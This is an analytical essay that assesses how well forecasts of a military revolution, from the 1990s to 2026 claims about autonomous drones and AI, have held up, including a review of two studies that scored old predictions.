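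The Joint Chiefs officially adopted much of this thinking in *Joint Vision 2010*, published in 1996. It promised that "information superiority" would improve manoeuvre, precision attack, protection and supply, and that the four together would give the United States "full spectrum dominance", the ability to prevail in any kind of military operation. *Joint Vision 2020*, published in 2000, repeated the promise but conceded that friction and the fog of war would remain. Its broad language is hard to check, but because it names a year, analysts could later grade it, along with the more sceptical forecast to 2020 that the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon also published in 2000.

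Meanwhile, forecasters were pushing back their dates. In 1994 Krepinevich wrote in The National Interest that the revolution would come "over the next several decades". Marshall told a Senate committee in May 1995 that his office was investigating a change that would take 20 to 50 years, which made 2045 a possible finishing date. Long-range precision weapons would then dominate much of warfare, and the main way of fighting would be to destroy an opponent at a distance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* (1995) reported the testimony with some sympathy, but called "revolution" an awkward word for something that might take fifty years and complained that some of its prophets exaggerated. It also forecast that striking 1,500 targets in the first hour might be possible in the "not-too-distant future", compared with the 150 individual targets that aircraft had hit on the first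 day of the Gulf War. That forecast is easy to check, but it measures effort rather than results.

### The small and the many

In *The Mesh and the Net* (1994), Martin Libicki, a researcher at the National Defense University in Washington, used the same trend in computing to make a different prediction. The computing power a dollar could buy had been doubling every 16 to 20 months, and he concluded that large, expensive platforms would eventually lose to "the small and the many", meaning millions of cheap sensors, transmitters and miniature weapons. Together these would find and hit any military object large enough to carry a person. He expected most elements of this battlefield to exist by 2010.

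Libicki described three stages. In the first, which he called pop-up warfare, both sides have precision weapons, so everything stays hidden except when it moves or fires. In the second, the United States spreads a "mesh" of sensors over a less advanced enemy. In the third, "fire-ant warfare", even weaker countries can shoot down the big radar aircraft the mesh depends on, so swarms of cheap devices have to replace them. He imagined sensors the size of bottle caps and projectiles the size of Coke bottles, some lying dormant for years until a signal activated them.

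The case for small sensors rests partly on physics. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so a radar ten times closer to its target needs only a ten-thousandth of the power. A hundred small radars, each covering a ten-mile radius, can match one enormous radar with a hundred-mile range. Small sensors can also make weapons cheaper. Libicki put guidance and control at up to 90% of the cost of a precision weapon, most of it for guidance. If the mesh supplies the target's location, weapons can be simpler and cheaper, and the attacker can afford enough of them to overwhelm the defences.

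Using many devices also improves reliability. If each device works 90% of the time, having at least one working 99% of the time requires two, or 100% spare capacity, but having at least ten working 99% of the time requires only fourteen, or 40% spare. By contrast, Libicki pointed out that an aircraft carrier needs so much protection in dangerous waters that a $10 billion force of ships and planes might exist to support 24 attack aircraft.

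That arithmetic holds only if the devices fail independently, and jamming can silence them all at once. If an enemy can jam the whole area 30% of the time, ten working devices will be available at most 70% of the time, however many the owner deploys. Libicki recognised that the radio links were the mesh's most prominent weakness, but argued that a jammer would have to transmit continuously in all directions, which takes a lot of energy and makes it an easy target. This is a fair point, but the jammer needs to survive only as long as the attack it is covering. His devices would also run on small batteries, which limits how well they can overcome interference.

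Libicki expected sensors to defeat stealth, the shaping and coating of aircraft to make them hard to detect by radar. He argued that cheaper computing helps only the seeker, who has to amplify signals, and not the hider, who has to suppress them. Michael Vickers left the outcome more open. In a 1996 paper on war between about 2015 and 2025, which Watts summarises, he described a competition between "hiders" and "finders". He thought the balance between getting information and denying it might mainly decide how armies fought. He also predicted that guided conventional weapons would approach nuclear ones in effectiveness, a claim very close to Ogarkov's.

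Vickers's version is probably sounder because he identifies what the outcome depends on, but it is also harder to prove wrong, since either side may win the competition. Libicki predicted a winner and a date. He hedged a little by adding that the turning points would come at different times in different places and would be visible only in retrospect, and by ending the book with an epilogue on why the small and the many might not win.

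### Gray's objections

The strategist Colin Gray thought the enthusiasts had mistaken a temporary advantage for a permanent one. Gray (1996), in *The Changing Nature of Warfare*, started from the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan's view that tactics have to change from time to time but the foundations of strategy do not. Gray accepted that the new weapons would matter and might sometimes decide a war. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, lists Gray's reservations, several of which are also forecasts.

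Gray expected opponents to adapt. In war, as in sport, "what worked yesterday might not work tomorrow, precisely because it worked yesterday". Krepinevich had expected this too, and both men could cite a long history of countermeasures. An American method of attack that kept working for decades against enemies who had studied it would be evidence against their view.

He also expected the technology to spread especially fast because so much of it came from commercial industry. The most demanding systems spread more slowly than he expected. Fifteen years later, Watts wrote that the United States had held a near monopoly on conventional precision strike since 1992. Anyone can buy a computer or a satellite navigation receiver, but connecting thousands of them to aircraft, missiles and trained staff is much harder. Krepinevich had argued in 1992 that this ability to integrate would be the hardest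 thing for a competitor to copy. Short-range guided weapons need less integration, and by 2011 several countries were making and selling guided rockets, shells and mortar rounds.

Gray also argued that new dependence would create new weaknesses, since a force that relies on superior information suffers most when the information stops. Older arms would persist, he said, and the new networks would often make them more effective. He quoted the American admiral J. C. Wylie, who held that the ultimate determinant in war was "the man on the scene with the gun". Stephen Biddle later developed a fuller theory of why older methods survive. But the forecast that older arms will persist is almost too safe, because some soldiers will carry rifles in any foreseeable war, and their presence would not show whether tanks or carriers had kept their value.

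Gray also thought that the enthusiasts were preparing for the wrong wars. They were working out how to fight the Gulf War better when many observers expected insurgencies and other small conflicts, in which strike networks might play only a secondary part. Wirtz considers this prescient given what followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, but notes that most of Gray's reservations came from well-known lessons of military history. Relying on familiar lessons is not a weakness if they were right. Gray's main weakness is that he did not say how soon any of this would happen. A government deciding what to buy needs to know whether opponents will adapt next year or in thirty years.

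### Watts's list of 2011

Watts, a former Air Force officer who had worked in Marshall's office, considered what other countries' precision weapons would do to the Americans, whereas Owens and the Joint Chiefs had mostly predicted the effects of American ones. He listed five changes that he thought likely by 2050, and guessed that the armed forces would have to start responding within 15 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2031. Several of his forecasts resemble Gray's general warnings, with specific places, ranges and numbers added.

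The first was that dependence on satellites and computer networks might become a major vulnerability. One Global Hawk reconnaissance drone could use up to 274 megabits per second of satellite capacity, and nearly 44% of the guided munitions in the 2003 air campaign relied partly on satellite navigation. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. Two years later, militants in Iraq intercepted video from American drones with software that cost as little as $25.95. Watts thought the best remedy was a weapon that could search for its target without being given an exact position. The Air Force had developed one and then dropped it, partly because senior officers were uneasy about autonomous weapons.

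Second, aircraft carriers and other surface warships might no longer survive within reach of an enemy's missiles. China was developing a ballistic missile to hit ships at 1,500 kilometres (about 810 nautical miles). The US Navy's main strike fighter could attack at only 390 to 450 nautical miles without refuelling, so a carrier that stayed out of the missile's range would be too far away to use it. But the attacker would first have to find the carrier, which half an hour after a sighting could be anywhere in an area of 700 square nautical miles. China had not yet tested the missile against a moving ship at sea. Watts called the end of the carrier era "conceivable".

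The third expectation was that better radars and air-defence missiles might erode the advantages of stealth. Watts then gave several reasons to doubt this, which directly answer Libicki. Computing helps forces hide as well as find each other. A modern stealth aircraft can change course as it detects new threats, and can alter a radar's signal and send it back so that the aircraft seems to be somewhere else. The evidence needed to settle the argument is secret, so outsiders should not put much confidence in either view.

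Fourth, guided shells, mortar rounds and missiles were likely to make massed ground forces, ports and bases highly vulnerable. In 2006 the Lebanese militia Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel. Nearly all were unguided, so it had to aim most of them at whole cities. With an accuracy of 30 to 50 metres, it could have targeted individual facilities. Watts therefore expected units to become smaller and more dispersed, but he expected armies to keep heavy armour because they would still have to fight at close quarters in towns and mountains.

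The last item followed from the others. It might become too difficult and costly for the United States to fight overseas in its usual way, by gathering a large army and air force near the enemy and supplying them through a few ports and airfields. More than three-quarters of the cargo for the 1991 war, about 3.15 million short tons in all, had travelled by sea. American planners assumed they could destroy an enemy's long-range missiles early and then proceed as usual. Watts answered that cheap short-range weapons held by scattered troops would still threaten the bases.

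These expectations are more useful than a general claim about revolution because each concerns a particular kind of force in a particular situation. But they are heavily hedged with "may" and "could", and Watts's summary of how much war would change was "it depends". He expected the armed forces to carry on much as before until a major war forced them to change.

### How long the American lead would last

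The forecasters disagreed about this at least as much as about the technology.

| Forecast | When the change was due | The American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Krepinevich, 1992 | 2002 to 2012, possibly later | Large for now, but a long-term monopoly would be "impractical" |
| Libicki, 1994 | Most elements by 2010 | A decade, probably two, of much weaker opponents |
| Owens, mid-1990s | About 2015 | Still in place when the system of systems was ready |
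| *Joint Vision 2010* and *2020* | 2010 and 2020 | Dominance in every kind of operation |
| Gray, 1996 | No date | Short-lived |
| Watts, 2011 | 2026 to 2031 | Coming to an end |

The official forecasts, which were also the most confident, depended on the American lead lasting. Owens's promise that a commander would have near-perfect sight of North Korea assumed that neither the North Koreans nor their suppliers could blind the sensors. The people who had thought longest about the revolution, including Marshall and Krepinevich, expected rivals to catch up, so their view on this point was closer to Gray's than to that of the Joint Chiefs.

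The forecasters were less successful at predicting who the rivals would be. In 1992 Krepinevich ranked Germany and Japan first among the countries that could compete immediately, and listed China among those that might be able to within twenty years. Marshall told the defence secretary that the most capable potential competitors were American allies and that Russia could not compete effectively for a decade or more. By 2011 Watts was most worried about China.

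## Current forecasts of autonomous warfare

Most forecasters today start where Watts stopped, with the American lead in precision weapons running out. In June, Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) set out the view of Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, that the United States will have no advantage in drones and artificial intelligence, the technologies he thinks are transforming war. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, had gone further in April, arguing in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that the changes in Ukraine already meet the criteria for a new RMA.

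Milley and Schmidt (2024) predicted in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* that increasingly autonomous weapons and powerful algorithms would dominate future wars. Mark Milley had recently retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, told the House of Lords on 1 September 2026 that every major defence institution would have to be reconsidered. According to UK Defence Journal, he called the American reforms of 2006, which rewrote doctrine and training for counterinsurgency, modest by comparison.

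Almost none of these forecasts has a date. Petraeus expects fully autonomous systems "in the months and years ahead". Milley and Schmidt write of "the next major conflict". *Offset X Evolved* (2025), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt chairs, says that the future of warfare is "already here", which leaves no deadline to check the forecast against.

Some of the forecasters also have money at stake. Schmidt discloses in his essay with Milley that he has long invested in defence technology companies. *America Must Prepare to Face the Foes of the Future* (Brose, 2025) argues that cheap autonomous systems can now wreck hardware that costs orders of magnitude more and is effectively irreplaceable. Christian Brose is president and chief strategy officer of Anduril, which sells such systems (Douthat, 2026, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*). The essay's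 examples are Ukrainian and Israeli surprise raids in June 2025, and surprise is the most favourable condition for a cheap weapon. Makers of older weapons can have a commercial interest too. Zagorodnyuk complains that the head of Rheinmetall, a German company that makes armoured vehicles, dismissed Ukraine's drones as unsophisticated.

### Machines that choose their own targets

One argument for autonomous weapons is that jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot. Scharre (2026) writes that many Ukrainian drones already guide themselves over the last several hundred metres to a target. He expects later ones to search wide areas, then identify and attack targets by themselves, and eventually to operate in swarms of thousands. Petraeus adds that the number of pilots limits how many remotely piloted drones can fly. UK Defence Journal quotes him as saying that without that limit, armies could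 launch "swarms for which we presently possess no adequate defense".

Jamming is a strong argument for terminal guidance, but a weaker one for letting drones choose their own targets. Keeping a drone pointed at a vehicle that a pilot has marked is much easier than deciding whether an unmarked vehicle is a tank or a tractor, and whose it is. Drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable also avoid jamming, and Russia uses many of them. The shortage of pilots is a better argument for full autonomy, since neither a cable nor terminal guidance lets one pilot control a hundred drones.

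Zagorodnyuk is more cautious about autonomy than about anything else. He calls fully autonomous weapons "still immature" and says most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human. He expects large effects when the technology matures but does not say when that will be.

*Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026) reports Petraeus's estimate that defenders can currently bring down 90% of drones. At that rate, five drones in a group of fifty would get through, and a hundred in a thousand. So a bigger attack does more damage even if the drones do not coordinate. Swarming adds something new only if it also lowers the share shot down, for instance by having the drones arrive from every direction at once.

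### Cheap weapons against expensive ones

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon, calls the present the era of "precise mass". Horowitz and Kahn define this in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* as the large-scale use of cheap, increasingly autonomous systems with very accurate guidance. In Lindsay's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz attributes it to AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and the spread of precision guidance, which is now about fifty years old. The idea is close to the "small and the many", which Libicki expected by 2010.

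Horowitz argues that the pursuit of precision has left the United States poorly prepared for a long war against a major power. In the Second World War, it might take a dozen bombers, each dropping dozens of bombs, to destroy one factory. After fifty years of better guidance, a single aircraft could fire one weapon through a chosen window, so the armed forces bought fewer and more expensive weapons. They had enough for small wars but would soon run out in a long one. Meanwhile, almost any country, and some militias, can now make weapons that are less capable but accurate enough.

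Much of the evidence consists of price comparisons. Milley and Schmidt write that ten $500 drones can immobilise a $10 million tank, a ratio of 2,000 to one. Horowitz notes that the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 in the Red Sea. Scharre makes the same point about firing $4 million Patriot missiles at Iranian Shahed drones, which cost about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates.

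These ratios leave out the value of what the defender was protecting. A $4 million interceptor is worth firing at any drone that has more than a 1-in-75 chance of destroying a $300 million aircraft. Supply is the greater problem. According to Scharre, the war with Iran used up roughly half of the American stock of Patriots, which will take years to replace. Cheap interceptors could improve both the cost ratio and the supply. One American model, Merops, costs about $15,000, so a defender could fire two at each $35,000 Shahed and still spend less than the attacker. If a Shahed costs only $7,000, the attacker still spends less. Scharre's costliest example, a $300 million radar aircraft, was also hit by Iranian missiles, so it is poor evidence about cheap drones.

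The forecasters disagree about whether cheap precision weapons help attackers or defenders. Milley and Schmidt think they will make offence much easier. Zagorodnyuk thinks they favour defence for now, because drones can spot and strike any large movement of troops. Both could be right if Milley and Schmidt mean raids on distant targets and Zagorodnyuk means taking ground. A government preparing to stop an invasion needs to know which kind of attack each forecast covers.

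### Obsolete tanks, aircraft and ships

Schmidt made the boldest claim about older forces in December 2023, when he told Axios that drones and other autonomous weapons "can replace tanks, artillery and mortars" (*U.S. not ready for era of robotic, AI world wars*, 2023). In the spring of 2026, Petraeus similarly advised Western armies to "scrap the armored battalions" and form drone battalions instead, according to Kyiv Post's *Ex-CIA Director Says US Must Learn ‘New Concept of Warfare’ From Ukraine*. He was milder in his September lecture, where he called many older systems "extraordinarily vulnerable" and said the role of combined-arms formations was changing. Both statements could be true even if tanks are subordinate but not obsolete.

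Horowitz and Zagorodnyuk, who make the most developed arguments for a transformation, reject the idea that older weapons are obsolete. Horowitz expects cheap systems to complement tanks and artillery. Zagorodnyuk says that Ukraine still depends on many other weapons, but that the balance between them has changed. An article in War on the Rocks likewise recommends that the US Navy add many autonomous ships to its large ones.

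Western armies have assumed that whoever controls the sky can move freely on the ground. Zagorodnyuk thinks the air has split into layers, so fighter aircraft may control the upper ones while small drones keep attacking soldiers from a hundred metres up. Crewed aircraft would then still do their old job, but it would help the army below less.

Other claims in this group are too vague to check. Milley and Schmidt write that the F-35 fighter "might struggle" against swarms, and that Chinese hypersonic missiles "could" sink American carriers before they leave Pearl Harbor. Those missiles are expensive and have little to do with autonomy. Preble, in *We Can't Buy Our Way Out*, describes American land, air and sea forces as "increasingly vulnerable" and adds that this is not a prediction. The claim can't be tested because it includes no date or measure of vulnerability.

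Zagorodnyuk's criterion for a real revolution is that forces that keep to the old methods become "decisively noncompetitive". He says only the future will determine whether the present changes meet it, which is honest but means his main claim cannot yet be proved wrong.

### Decisions at machine speed

In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, Petraeus and Flanagan wrote earlier in 2026 that autonomous systems would "very soon" stop operating individually and would, over time, form units as large as a battalion that share information and coordinate by themselves. They predicted that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

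Milley and Schmidt expect AI to enter "every aspect" of planning and fighting in the next major conflict. AI might simulate thousands of plans before a commander chooses one. They report that China has an AI commander with full authority in virtual war games but bars AI from making command decisions in live operations. They also warn that AI models in war games tend to escalate suddenly, even to nuclear war, which is a reason to make decisions more slowly.

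Milley and Schmidt's forecast has partly come true. According to Scharre, the Americans used large language models to rank targets and plan strikes against Iran in 2026, probably the first significant use of such models in combat. That still falls well short of "every aspect". Milley and Schmidt also expected ground robots to lead the first phase of any future war, but the American campaign relied on traditional airpower. They may have meant land wars, or a later period, since they gave no date.

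Petraeus and Flanagan's claim holds only if human approval is the slow step. Zagorodnyuk says that Ukraine's shared battlefield map has already cut the time from detection to strike to minutes, and sometimes seconds, with people still deciding whether to strike. The few seconds that full automation would save make little difference against a soldier crossing a field. Waiting for approval is a much greater handicap in defending against hundreds of incoming drones or in a fight between two swarms, so the forecast is plausible for those cases but doubtful as a general rule.

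Horowitz expects people to keep making decisions about war for a long time, but not to supervise every weapon until it hits. He points out that nobody supervises a bullet after a soldier fires it and that jamming will often make supervision impossible. He worries more about autocracies, which have a stronger incentive to replace soldiers they do not trust.

### The advantage of going first

Hauschild reports Petraeus's view that whoever gets swarms first "will have made a leap forward", perhaps enough to decide the war in Ukraine. Horowitz's theory suggests that the advantage would be brief. Going first helps most when a technology is expensive, complicated and purely military, as stealth was. Drones and AI are mostly commercial, so rivals can copy them. Horowitz also notes that Prussia beat France in 1870 with the railway, the rifle and the telegraph, none of which it had invented.

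Scharre agrees that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. He puts Chinese AI models only a few months behind American ones, and cites Stephen Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. So he promises the United States only a small lead that it must keep renewing.

Petraeus argues more broadly that the advantage goes to institutions that "learn faster than their adversaries". This is probably true but hard to test, because people can describe the winner of any war as the faster learner unless someone measured the speed of learning beforehand. Hvylya's *Ukraine updates drone software every two weeks* reports one attempt at this, in which Petraeus and Flanagan compare those updates with the 15 to 20 months that NATO takes to revise its doctrine. But updating software and revising doctrine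 are different tasks, so a better measure would be the time each side takes to field an answer to the same new threat.

### Tests for the five claims

The forecasters rarely say what would prove them wrong, so the tests below are stricter than their forecasts. Where they wrote "soon" or gave no date, the deadline is about three years, or five for forces that governments replace slowly.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would count against it | Deadline |
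|---|---|---|---|
| Machines choose and attack targets at scale | An army makes thousands of attacks a month with weapons that find and select their own targets | People still pick the target in nearly all drone attacks | End of 2029 |
| Cheap drones beat expensive platforms | Attackers keep inflicting losses greater than their own costs on defenders who have plenty of cheap interceptors | Such defenders stop most drones for less than the drones cost | End of 2029 |
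| Tanks, crewed aircraft and large ships are obsolete | Forces that can afford them stop replacing them because something else does the job better | Those forces keep buying them and sending them into combat | End of 2031 |
| Decisions move at machine speed | In repeated exercises between similar forces, the side without human approval usually wins, even after counting its mistaken attacks | Approval makes little difference, or mistakes cancel the gain | End of 2029 |
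| The first adopter gains a decisive lead | The first side to use swarms on a large scale wins ground or a settlement before its enemy can copy or counter them | The enemy catches up and the front hardly moves | A year after the first such use |

According to Scharre's essay, the Pentagon has committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 cheap drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each, and the US Army wants at least a million by 2028. An earlier programme, Replicator, aimed for thousands of autonomous systems but delivered hundreds. Meeting the new targets would show that the United States can build drones in quantity, but not that the drones win battles.

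### The case for slow change

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the best reason to expect these changes to take decades. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. Such a technology keeps improving and spreads into nearly every activity, but it brings large gains only after many other things change. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

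Armies and navies were similarly slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio by 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914, but Germany did not equip its whole air force with it until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Officers might also resist swarms that take decisions away from them.

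Forecasters of the time also imagined electric rays that would destroy armies, but electricity's main effects came through communications. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". If AI follows this pattern, its greatest military effects may come from supply, maintenance and factory output, and the current attention to killer robots may look as misplaced as the earlier attention to electric rays.

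The theory may not fit attack drones that find their own targets. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, a narrower invention that spread quickly. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Attack drones of this kind may be more like submarines than like electricity, so they could spread within ten years even if armies took forty to absorb AI as a whole. Some of their evidence for delay is also doubtful. Ding and Dafoe cite the army's electrically powered machine guns of the 1950s as a late adoption of electric firing, but armies may have had no earlier use for them.

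Ding and Dafoe also disagree with Scharre about who benefits. Because a general-purpose technology depends on civilian engineers and industry, they expect countries with a strong civilian base in the technology to stay ahead. Russia, for example, pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity as Britain did.

### Why faster software is not enough

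AI is now improving faster than forecasters recently expected. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model that predicted the fastest progress had put the chance of this happening by then below 4%. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, even the forecaster among them who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

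The same group had also made the opposite error, predicting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure the group later raised to 75%. Its forecast dates therefore need a wide margin, but the recent acceleration makes it unwise to assume that AI will develop as slowly as electricity did.

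Armies still need factories, explosives, batteries, trained crews and commanders who know how to use the resulting force. Suppose a new drone force takes one year for software, then two for production, then two for training and reorganisation. Writing the software ten times faster would cut the total only from five years to about four. Extra money also helps only up to a point. The American budget request for 2027 includes $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, and Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026) reports Petraeus and Flanagan's warning that hardware without matching doctrine leads to waste. Krepinevich made much the same complaint in 1992.

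That example assumes AI speeds up only the software. AI could also help to design weapons, plan production and handle the paperwork of buying them, which Horowitz lists among its simplest military uses. Where an army already has millions of drones with cameras and suitable processors, new software could make many of them autonomous within weeks. Ukraine and Russia are much closer to that position than the United States. By Scharre's figures, the US Army is acquiring 50,000 drones, while Ukraine makes four million a year.

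War also shortens the delays. It took the First World War, along with acts of Congress and presidential orders, to make the US Navy rely on radio. For years the Pentagon failed to buy enough vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. After the defence secretary made them a priority in 2007, the Pentagon fielded 10,000 in about eighteen months.

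## Studies that scored old forecasts

Few people have gone back to check forecasts of a military revolution. In 2018 the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon graded his own forecast, made in 2000, of how 29 military technologies would develop by 2020. The same year, two scientists at the US Army's research laboratory had ten experts score 81 predictions from the 1990s. The forecasts scored well in both studies, but the studies mainly measured whether technologies had appeared or improved, rather than whether they had changed the results of wars.

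### O'Hanlon's 29 technologies

O'Hanlon wrote his 2000 book, *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*, to challenge the enthusiasts. They often cited Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, and many argued that vehicles, rockets and biotechnology were starting to improve at similar rates. O'Hanlon tested this claim one technology at a time. He asked what physics allowed, read the engineering literature and then showed his estimates to experts, including some at American weapons laboratories.

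Physical limits quickly ruled out some forecasts. Enthusiasts expected new sensors to make the oceans transparent, but light and radar waves penetrate at most 100 to 200 metres of seawater, and sonar was already a mature technology. Radar also has trouble detecting objects beyond the horizon. O'Hanlon (2018), in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, gives the distance to the horizon in miles as roughly 90 times the square root of the radar's height in miles. An aircraft nine miles up can therefore detect a ship about 270 miles away, but would have to fly four times as high to double that range. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *War in Taiwan*, he also recalls plans for tanks a quarter of the usual weight and for vehicles that would cross rough ground at 125 miles an hour by 2010. He found no trends in engines or armour that supported these plans.

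O'Hanlon used three grades to forecast how far each technology would advance. "Moderate" meant an improvement of a few per cent, or at most 20% or so, over twenty years. "High" meant a technology would do its job perhaps 50 to 100% better. "Revolutionary" meant it would accomplish important battlefield tasks that nobody could attempt before. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, published in 2018, he compared these forecasts with what had happened.

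| Forecast in 2000 | Number of technologies | O'Hanlon's verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | Both stand (computer hardware and software) |
| High | 8 | Seven fall to moderate, and robotics rises to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | Seventeen stand, and radar and missiles rise to high |

So 19 of the 29 grades stood, or 66%. O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, while acknowledging that some might object. But none of the eight technologies for which he had predicted high progress stayed in that grade. The seven that disappointed him were chemical and biological sensors, radio and laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, non-lethal weapons and biological weapons. Most had progressed in the laboratory but little in the field. A new American detector, for example, still took up to 15 minutes to identify a fairly narrow range of biological agents at close quarters.

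A forecaster who wrote "moderate" beside every technology would have scored 24 out of 29 (83%), five more than O'Hanlon, without doing any research. But the forecast would have been useless, because it would have missed computer hardware, computer software, robotics, radar and missiles, the technologies a government planning its forces most needed to know about. Simple accuracy gives jet fuel, which hardly changed, the same weight as computers, so it rewards predicting that little will happen.

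A fairer test is how well O'Hanlon identified the big changes. By his reckoning, three technologies turned out to be revolutionary. He had predicted two of them, put the third a grade too low, and rated nothing else revolutionary. Computers were an easy call by 2000, but leaving out everything else was not, given the enthusiasm at the time. Someone who took the enthusiasts' view to its extreme and rated every technology revolutionary would have scored 3 out of 29. O'Hanlon was therefore right about the main dispute, although his middle grade gave readers no useful information.

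He graded his own forecasts, and he admits that the grades are loose. He reports that infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as twenty years earlier, and that a modern fighter engine might have twice the thrust of the previous generation's. Both seem to meet his definition of at least "high" progress, but he kept both at moderate. Raising those two grades would cut his score to 17 out of 29 (59%) and the lazy forecaster's to 22 (76%).

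O'Hanlon also uses "revolutionary" in two senses. In his forecast to 2040, he uses the stricter one, defining it as progress that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete. Drones did not meet that definition, because he found that they had generally not displaced earlier systems. They met the looser one because they could watch a place for many hours and then strike it without risking a pilot.

### Why combinations were hardest to foresee

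O'Hanlon thinks he underestimated drones because he had looked at technologies one by one. Processors shrank, sensors and satellite links improved, and together they made drones more useful than any one of these advances suggested. How drones were used also depended on choices by the Air Force and the CIA that no study of engines or radios would have predicted. In the 1990s the US Air Force had unmanned aircraft but preferred to drop bombs from crewed ones. By O'Hanlon's account in the ChinaTalk interview, the CIA decided to arm drones because it had particular people to find and no fleet of stealth aircraft, and the Air Force followed because it did not want to be second-best at air attack.

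O'Hanlon's other large miss was the vulnerability of computerised forces to hacking, which he says may be the most consequential development of the whole period. It did not lower his score because it was not one of the 29 technologies.

This finding rests on only two cases, but it is relevant to the Soviet and American forecasts. The reconnaissance-strike complex and Owens's "system of systems" both combined many technologies, run by large organisations against an enemy trying to break them. A good record of forecasting separate technologies is weak evidence that anyone can predict how such a system will perform.

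### Eighty-one predictions for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked for works from the 1990s that predicted the military technology of 2020. They kept five sources: a war novel by Ralph Peters, a magazine article, Michael Vickers's 1996 paper, a US Army project and O'Hanlon's book. After merging similar predictions, they had 81 short statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

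The ten judges were senior civilian scientists working for the US Army. Each scored the statements in their own field from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and every statement had at least four judges. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the subject best.

The average mark was 0.76. Predictions about information (sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, while those about physical things (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. Sensing did best, at 0.95, and weapons fired at targets in direct view did worst, at 0.50. If a mark of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information predictions succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

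Part of the difference comes from contradictory predictions. The physical list includes a forecast that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms and another that one would operate on an aerial gunship. It has a similar pair about lasers. Only one forecast in each pair could be entirely right, so these pairs lower the average whatever happened. But leaving out all four forecasts would raise the physical average only to between about 0.67 and 0.72, so most of the gap would remain. The most likely reason for it is that computing had been getting steadily cheaper for decades, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

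The overall score of 0.76 deserves less trust. Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts that were vague or had no date, including Krepinevich's 1992 assessment, so the score covers only an unusually clear minority of forecasts. About a third of the predictions came from O'Hanlon, the sceptic, and some of those were predictions of no change ("Tanks will be no lighter than in the 1990s"). The score therefore does not measure how accurate believers in a revolution were, and it is not independent of O'Hanlon's own grading.

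Other predictions were too easy, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield," which was a safe guess in 2000. It is hard to say whether 0.76 is impressive without knowing how a cautious guesser would have done on the same list.

Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' hedges, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which made the scoring harsh. The judges also had to guess what some forecasts meant. One forecast was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. That is true if a swarm is any large group of drones, but much more doubtful if the drones have to coordinate with each other.

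The largest problem is the standard for success, which counted a prediction as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in even experimental use. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because wars and budgets depend on politics, and they wanted to judge the technology alone. That is sensible for a laboratory deciding what to research, but a system that meets the standard may still fail in war. For example, one statement on the list says that a commander will be able to see every enemy platform on a screen. A display could pass its trials and still show nothing useful once the enemy hid its tanks and jammed the drones.

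They also counted only the predictions that people made, not the important technologies that nobody predicted. They rightly say this may be a far more profound limitation than the others. Their most favorable figure, 89%, is the share of predictions that pointed to research that had made progress and still attracted funding. Laboratories like theirs decide where much of that funding goes, so the figure partly measures their own enthusiasm.

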